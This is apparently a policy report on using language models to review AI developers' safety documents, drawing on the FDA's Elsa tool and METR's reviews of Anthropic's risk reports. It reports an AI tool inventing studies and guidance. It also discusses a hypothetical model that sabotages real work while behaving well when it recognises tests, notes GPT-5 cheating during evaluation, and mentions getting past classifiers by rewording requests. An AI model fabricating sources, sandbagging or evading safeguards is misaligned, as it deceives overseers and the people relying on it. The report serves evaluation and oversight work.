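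About 6,000 FDA employees used Elsa each week in its first month, according to *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025), a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. By December more than 70% of staff used it, based on agency figures in Mendez (2025), *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*. Elsa was voluntary when it launched, so its popularity suggests that staff found it useful for something. But in July the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that most were using it for organisational work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. High usage is therefore weak evidence that Elsa can review an application.

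### Invented studies and invented guidance

In late July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that anything staff didn't have time to double-check was unreliable, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025).

NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* describes a similar problem with the agency's own rules. A reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies citing FDA guidance, because it invented guidance documents. One supposed quotation was so believable that colleagues searched the FDA's network for its source. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a legal reference they knew existed and got a broken one.

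Makary told CNN he hadn't heard those specific concerns. The FDA's parent department told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But it acknowledged to NOTUS that all language models hallucinate, and pointed to the FDA's guardrails, disclaimers and training.

In June, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate". He later clarified that he meant cases where staff use it with a document library and it must cite what it finds. Without a library, he said, it could hallucinate like any other model.

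The staff accounts and Walsh's clarification are partly compatible. The reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to the agency's files, so it may have been answering questions about guidance from its training alone. But Walsh's narrower claim was too strong, because legal research tools that cite real documents still misstate what is in them.

The staff accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that an expert won't always recognise an invented source on sight, since the reviewer's colleagues had to search for it.

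### From Elsa 1.0 to 4.0

Elsa's access to files was limited partly because of a lack of trust in the vendor. The first version ran on Anthropic's Claude, and the reviewer told NOTUS that the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see its files. The engineers also lacked the security clearances needed to work inside the agency.

*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA later moved Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini. In December 2025 the FDA offered all employees optional AI agents for multi-step tasks. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. Staff who use the connected data no longer have to upload documents to each chat. The FDA says the models don't train on companies' data and that human experts verify all of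 Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs.

Connecting the files removes one cause of invented answers but creates other risks. Athni points out that a retrieval error can now spread through a review instead of staying in one chat. Checking for such errors requires staff, and the FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025, though it later rehired some. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on summaries will gradually get worse at judging the original evidence.

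Combining companies' filings in one system also creates a legal risk. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), a Skadden lawyer's account of a conference, explains that the FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's. The old, separate systems made accidental mixing difficult, and HALO could make it easier. Officials replied that HALO records which sources an answer came from. An AI regulator that put every developer's confidential filings in one searchable database would face the same problem. A model could suggest a question about one company's safeguards because of something it had found in a rival's Model Report. A separate index for each company would be safer, with comparisons across companies limited to public documents.

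### Who has measured Elsa's accuracy

*FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* reports that the department did not respond when BioSpace asked how the FDA evaluated Elsa's accuracy. The FDA now has an internal system, REN Bench, that tests language models against the agency's own data. Turow describes the system but reports no results from it.

The one accuracy figure officials gave the conference was 98%, for AI-assisted redaction, which removes companies' confidential information before the FDA releases documents to the public. Turow doesn't explain what the percentage measures. If confidential passages are rare, the software could score high and still miss many of them. The FDA would need to publish the share of confidential passages that the software misses, since those can harm a company.

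In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's technology plans fully met six of eight good practices for strategic planning (GAO's *Strategic Plan*). The audit examined plans and performance metrics for large technology projects and did not assess the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

The people responsible for the tool have also changed repeatedly. By July 2026 Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left, and it was unclear who governed AI across the agency (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). Kyle Diamantas submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and by 1 December the FDA's parent department had named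 Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, the agency's third leader of the year (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

### A test on drug labels

The best public evidence on one of Elsa's tasks comes from a test of other models. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and the FDA, contains more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels. A language model drafted the questions, and FDA experts helped set the criteria. A drug label is a long document on a medicine's uses, doses and risks. FDA staff compare labels when a company applies to sell a generic drug.

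Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, answered under three conditions. Some questions needed information from one section of the label and others from two. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| What the model received | One section | Two sections |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 22% | 34% |
| The full label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

The models did much better when someone had already found the right passages. Giving a model a whole document and asking whether it meets a requirement corresponds to the middle row of the table, and a system card can be longer than a drug label. The difference in performance is a reason to keep searching and grading as separate steps.

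GPT-5.1 answered 52% of the two-section questions correctly without the label and only 46% with it, possibly because it declined too many questions. The test included some questions whose answers weren't in the label. The strongest models declined almost all of these, but they also declined many whose answers were there. GPT-5.2's scores imply that about 45% of its refusals were mistaken. In a check of a safety framework, a mistaken refusal could lead to a false report that the framework omits something.

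The search software also performed poorly. Keyword search did better than two methods that match meaning, but its top ten results still missed about a fifth of the relevant passages for questions that involved only one section. Its advantage may be smaller on safety frameworks, because developers use different words for the same practice.

The test probably understates what the models can do. A language model graded the answers, and people who checked the filter for faulty questions found that its precision averaged only 0.80, so some answers marked wrong may be right. The test also didn't include Gemini, which now powers Elsa, and stronger models have since appeared. But the test does show that an agency can help build a detailed public test of its own work without releasing confidential filings, since drug labels are public. An AI regulator could do the same with published frameworks and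 system cards.

### Uses that nobody planned for

Staff may use a tool in ways that differ from its official purpose. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency wasn't using AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the May conference, officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising. Turow advises companies to check such letters for signs of AI-generated reasoning that no person has reviewed. Companies are also building their own AI tools to find problems in their submissions before the FDA does.

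The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, had a similar problem. Its inspector general found staff using two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, to draft clinical notes without the safeguards for high-impact uses, according to *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) on the news blog Bureaucracy Times. The department had compared the chatbots to search engines. Its system for reporting patient-safety problems had no category for AI, which would make errors caused by the chatbots hard to count. The fixes are due in April 2027, but the officials responsible for them have left.

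The inspector general's office also uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections of VA healthcare facilities, according to Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. An AI regulator would do something similar with a developer's answers to a request for information. Turow mentions that the European Medicines Agency also has an AI initiative, Regulus, but doesn't describe its results.

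Working with clinical notes differs from reviewing filings, but the lesson about unplanned uses applies to both. If an AI regulator approves a tool for finding passages, some officials will eventually ask it whether a company broke the law. The regulator can keep a log of what staff ask and have someone read a sample every month. It can also add a field to its error reports to record whether a model contributed to the mistake.

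### Where these tools seem to work

The evidence is too thin to rank agencies' tools by reliability, but it suggests that a model needs to be given the relevant documents. The worst reported failures at the FDA involved studies and guidance that Elsa seems to have recalled or invented, and the models in the drug-label test did worst when they were given no label. Giving the model the right passages helped far more than giving it everything.

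The task should also have an answer that a person can check quickly. A reviewer can look up a guidance document in a minute, but can't easily check a summary of a hundred studies. Steven Musser, an FDA official responsible for food research, told the conference that AI tools don't judge the quality of scientific evidence. If 100 papers conclude that a substance is dangerous and three conclude that it isn't, a tool may report the count without assessing which studies were better. A language model reading a system card could similarly give too much weight to twenty weak safety tests and too little to one good test that the developer's model failed.

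Musser also warned that answers can vary from one query to the next. Other officials at the conference treated prompt testing as part of quality control. Regulators need to repeat those tests when they change models. When the FDA replaced Claude with Gemini, for instance, any error rate it had measured for Claude might not apply to Gemini.

The AI Office and Cal OES could also publish the number of documents in their tests, the share of known omissions that the tool found, the number of false alarms, and the time officials spent with and without the tool, including time spent checking its output. Developers could then judge how much weight to give a finding, and an auditor could verify the figures.

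## What documents alone cannot show

Even a tool that read every filing perfectly would leave officials with questions that the filings can't answer. It helps to keep four questions about a developer's document apart:

| Question | What the text can establish | What else a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document complete? | Whether it covers every required element, apart from redacted passages | Usually nothing |
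| Is it consistent? | Whether it contradicts itself, earlier versions or public records | The company's unpublished records |
| Is it true? | Very little | Logs, interviews and tests |
| Is the model safe? | Very little | Tests of the model and its safeguards, and expert judgement of the results |

A company's document can be complete, consistent and true even when its model is dangerous. For example, the company might report that its model gave novices useful help with a pathogen in 30% of trials, and that it released the model anyway. Another company might leave out a required element even though its model is harmless.

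A company can also reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but thought the report's evidence inadequate. A careful reader could have noticed that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which is hard to detect without the individual answers. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model.

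### Where the gaps come from

A developer decides what to test and which results to publish. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about keeping control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

An outside evaluation cited in a system card may still rely mainly on information from the developer. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

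Tests can also fail to reach the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper bound on what the model could do. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. Anthropic's clearest evaluations had reached that point by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

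A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it sabotages 5% of real assignments but none that it thinks are tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The developer would measure a sabotage rate of 1% and could report that figure in good faith. Evaluators are more likely to notice the problem if they can read the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also found many instances of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

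A company's use of its own unreleased models leaves little public trace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Cal OES receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developers write those summaries too.

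Finally, a clear and specific passage can describe a safeguard that isn't running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's headline figure of 133 million contractor chats appears to come from the same gap. Staff who described the classifiers during those months may well have believed they were on. Both a language model and most officials would have graded such a description "specific".

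### METR's work at Anthropic

The best recent example of what documents leave out concerns the same 186-page August report, which covered, among other subjects, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to test and protect each new model. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped the work up considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at double the earlier pace.

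METR then got an unusually close look at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, using about two and a half people's time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

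METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

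In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In a separate estimate for October, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The August report covered the period up to July, so these figures, which run to October, don't by themselves contradict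 it.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

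The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter anyway, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

### What a reader of the published report could have noticed

The public version of the August report did contain some clues:

- "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a ceiling without a central estimate or a range. A speed-up of 1.2 fits it, and so does 1.97.
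- The ceiling is the same number as the threshold in Anthropic's policy.
- Anthropic acknowledged that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements, so they couldn't show that the speed-up was small.
- It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", in the words of ai.rud.is.
- It had rewritten two thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

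The change to the weapons threshold is unrelated to research speed, but it is a good reason to check every other definition in the document. A language model given the report, the policy and their earlier versions could plausibly have found all five clues within a day of publication. None of the clues reveals the private estimate, but together they make it obvious to ask Anthropic for its central estimate and how wide the range is. A candid answer would have revealed the most important difference between the two versions about twelve weeks before METR published its review.

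Some of what METR found was therefore in the private version of the document. A regulator with only the private and public versions could have asked a language model to compare them and found that Anthropic was less sure than its public wording suggested. Judging whether Anthropic's private figures were right required the unreleased models' scores and access to staff who could explain them.

METR reviewed a different section of the August report, the one on misalignment, using only Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call that review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find holes in an argument, but they have to take the underlying data on trust.

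### Getting the missing evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from those that examine the same safety claims by different methods. A regulator needs some of each, because checking the developer's work can expose errors such as a miscounted survey, and using different methods can expose a weakness that the developer never looked for.

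A regulator's own tests give the most direct evidence of whether a model is safe. The AI Office may run them when documents fall short, and METR already gives it technical assistance. But METR had trouble testing Mythos 5, which suggests that even specialists can run out of hard enough tasks. A regulator that tests only public models will also miss the risks from models that developers use only internally.

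*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by GovAI, proposes that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework promises a risk assessment before every release, for example, the reviewer can list the year's releases and ask for the dated assessment of each. The review doesn't show whether the framework is any good, since a company could comply fully with weak promises. Such reviews also cost money and give more people access to confidential information.

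Audits can go further. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power and how it makes safety decisions, and to interview staff. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can be risky inside a company that never releases it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

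| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
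| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A review of public documents alone arguably falls short of AAL-1. METR's autumn work had some features of AAL-2, such as access to extensive internal data, but it focused on one risk and used records that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could have left something out of those records to deceive METR. Nothing suggests that it did, but this kind of assessment can't rule it out.

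More assessments with inside access are coming. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and redactions mostly didn't affect METR's conclusions (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

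Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency.

Whistleblowers can reveal that staff don't follow a written practice, or that managers suppressed a bad result. They are less help with failures nobody has noticed. During the eleven months of Anthropic's classifier gap, perhaps no employee knew enough to report it.

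Penalties for false statements have a similar limit. They give a company a reason to check its claims before publishing them, but SB 53 excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may also have been literally true. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the deterrent may come mostly from publicity and the risk of an investigation.

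### Does cheap document review help or harm?

The argument for reviewing documents with a language model is that other evidence takes a long time to gather. Suppose an official needs a week to check one answer against a company's records and with its staff. Checking all 300 answers from a review of twelve frameworks would take almost six years. If a language model helps narrow the list to the 15 most doubtful answers, checking those takes less than four months.

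Document review can also make later checks possible. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification, because companies have published so few precise claims to verify. An official who keeps asking for central estimates, dates and test conditions will gradually collect precise claims that can be checked.

The main danger is false assurance. If an agency announces that a framework "passed", journalists, customers and politicians may conclude that the model is safe. Managers at the agency may conclude the same and put off inspections. Brundage and colleagues worry that even audits could become a checkbox exercise, and document review is already much closer to being one.

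Relying on documents alone can also reward the wrong companies. Some will write to suit the regulator's software, as public companies have done for investors' software. Even if none do, candour can attract scrutiny. If two developers have the same five weaknesses, but one discloses four and the other none, a system that counts reported problems will send inspectors to the more honest company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A regulator's software would have found less to flag in a vaguer report.

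These dangers seem manageable if the review produces questions for the developer and never a grade. An agency can limit its public statements to completeness, such as saying that a framework "covers all ten required matters". It can treat a missing number as seriously as a bad one, so that developers don't benefit from being vague. It can also reserve some inspections for passages that the model rated highly.

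If the agency used five of the 15 checks in the example on highly rated passages chosen at random, it would start to learn whether high ratings go with good practice. It would learn slowly, because even if all five passages proved true, as many as 45% of such passages could be false. After 30 checks with no false passages, that upper limit would fall to about 10%.

An agency that lacks the staff to follow up on its document reviews, though, may be better off not publicising them, because a clean result that nobody intends to test reassures the public without justification.

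### From a flag to a test

Suppose a developer states in its framework that "classifiers screen all traffic for biological-weapons content". The AI Office's language model grades the sentence "specific", then searches the company's other documents to check which users the safeguard covers. It finds a system card saying that contractors rate answers from the developer's model on a separate platform. Neither document mentions classifiers on that platform, so the AI Office's model flags a possible gap.

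An official reads both passages and agrees that "all traffic" is doubtful. The flag isn't evidence of a violation, because the classifiers may well run on the contractors' platform too. The office therefore sends the developer a request for information with four questions:

1. By what routes can anyone, including staff and contractors, send requests to the model?
2. How many requests a month does each route carry?
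3. What share of them did the classifiers screen in each month of the past year?
4. Who checks that the classifiers are on, and when did they last do so?

METR has used a similar method. OpenAI's answers to its "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. Here the company replies with these figures for the latest month:

| Route | Requests a month | Share screened |
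|---|---|---|
| Public app | 900 million | 99.9% |
| API | 400 million | 99.8% |
| Contractor platform | 12 million | "Screened by default" |

The company has not given a figure for the contractors' platform. If the classifiers were off there, they would still have screened about 99% of all requests, so a single company-wide figure would have hidden the problem. Asking in the letter for a separate figure for each route was therefore useful.

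The office asks for the missing figure, and the company replies that it doesn't keep logs for that platform. Since the answer isn't in the documents, the office runs a test, using an account on each of the three routes to send the same 100 prompts. The prompts resemble dangerous requests closely enough to trigger the classifiers, but a full answer to any of them would be harmless. The classifiers block 97 on the public app, 96 on the API and none on the contractors' platform.

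The statement about "all traffic" was therefore false on the day of the test. Officials still need configuration records, interviews and any stored chats to find out when the gap began, whether anyone at the company knew, and whether any contractor obtained dangerous help. Once the company has turned the classifiers on, the office should repeat the test with new prompts, because the company could have tuned its system to the old ones.

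If the classifiers had blocked 95 of the 100 prompts on the contractors' platform, the office could have settled the question about coverage, but it still wouldn't have known whether a determined person could get past the classifiers by rewording a request. To find that out, it would need skilled testers who keep trying after the first refusal.
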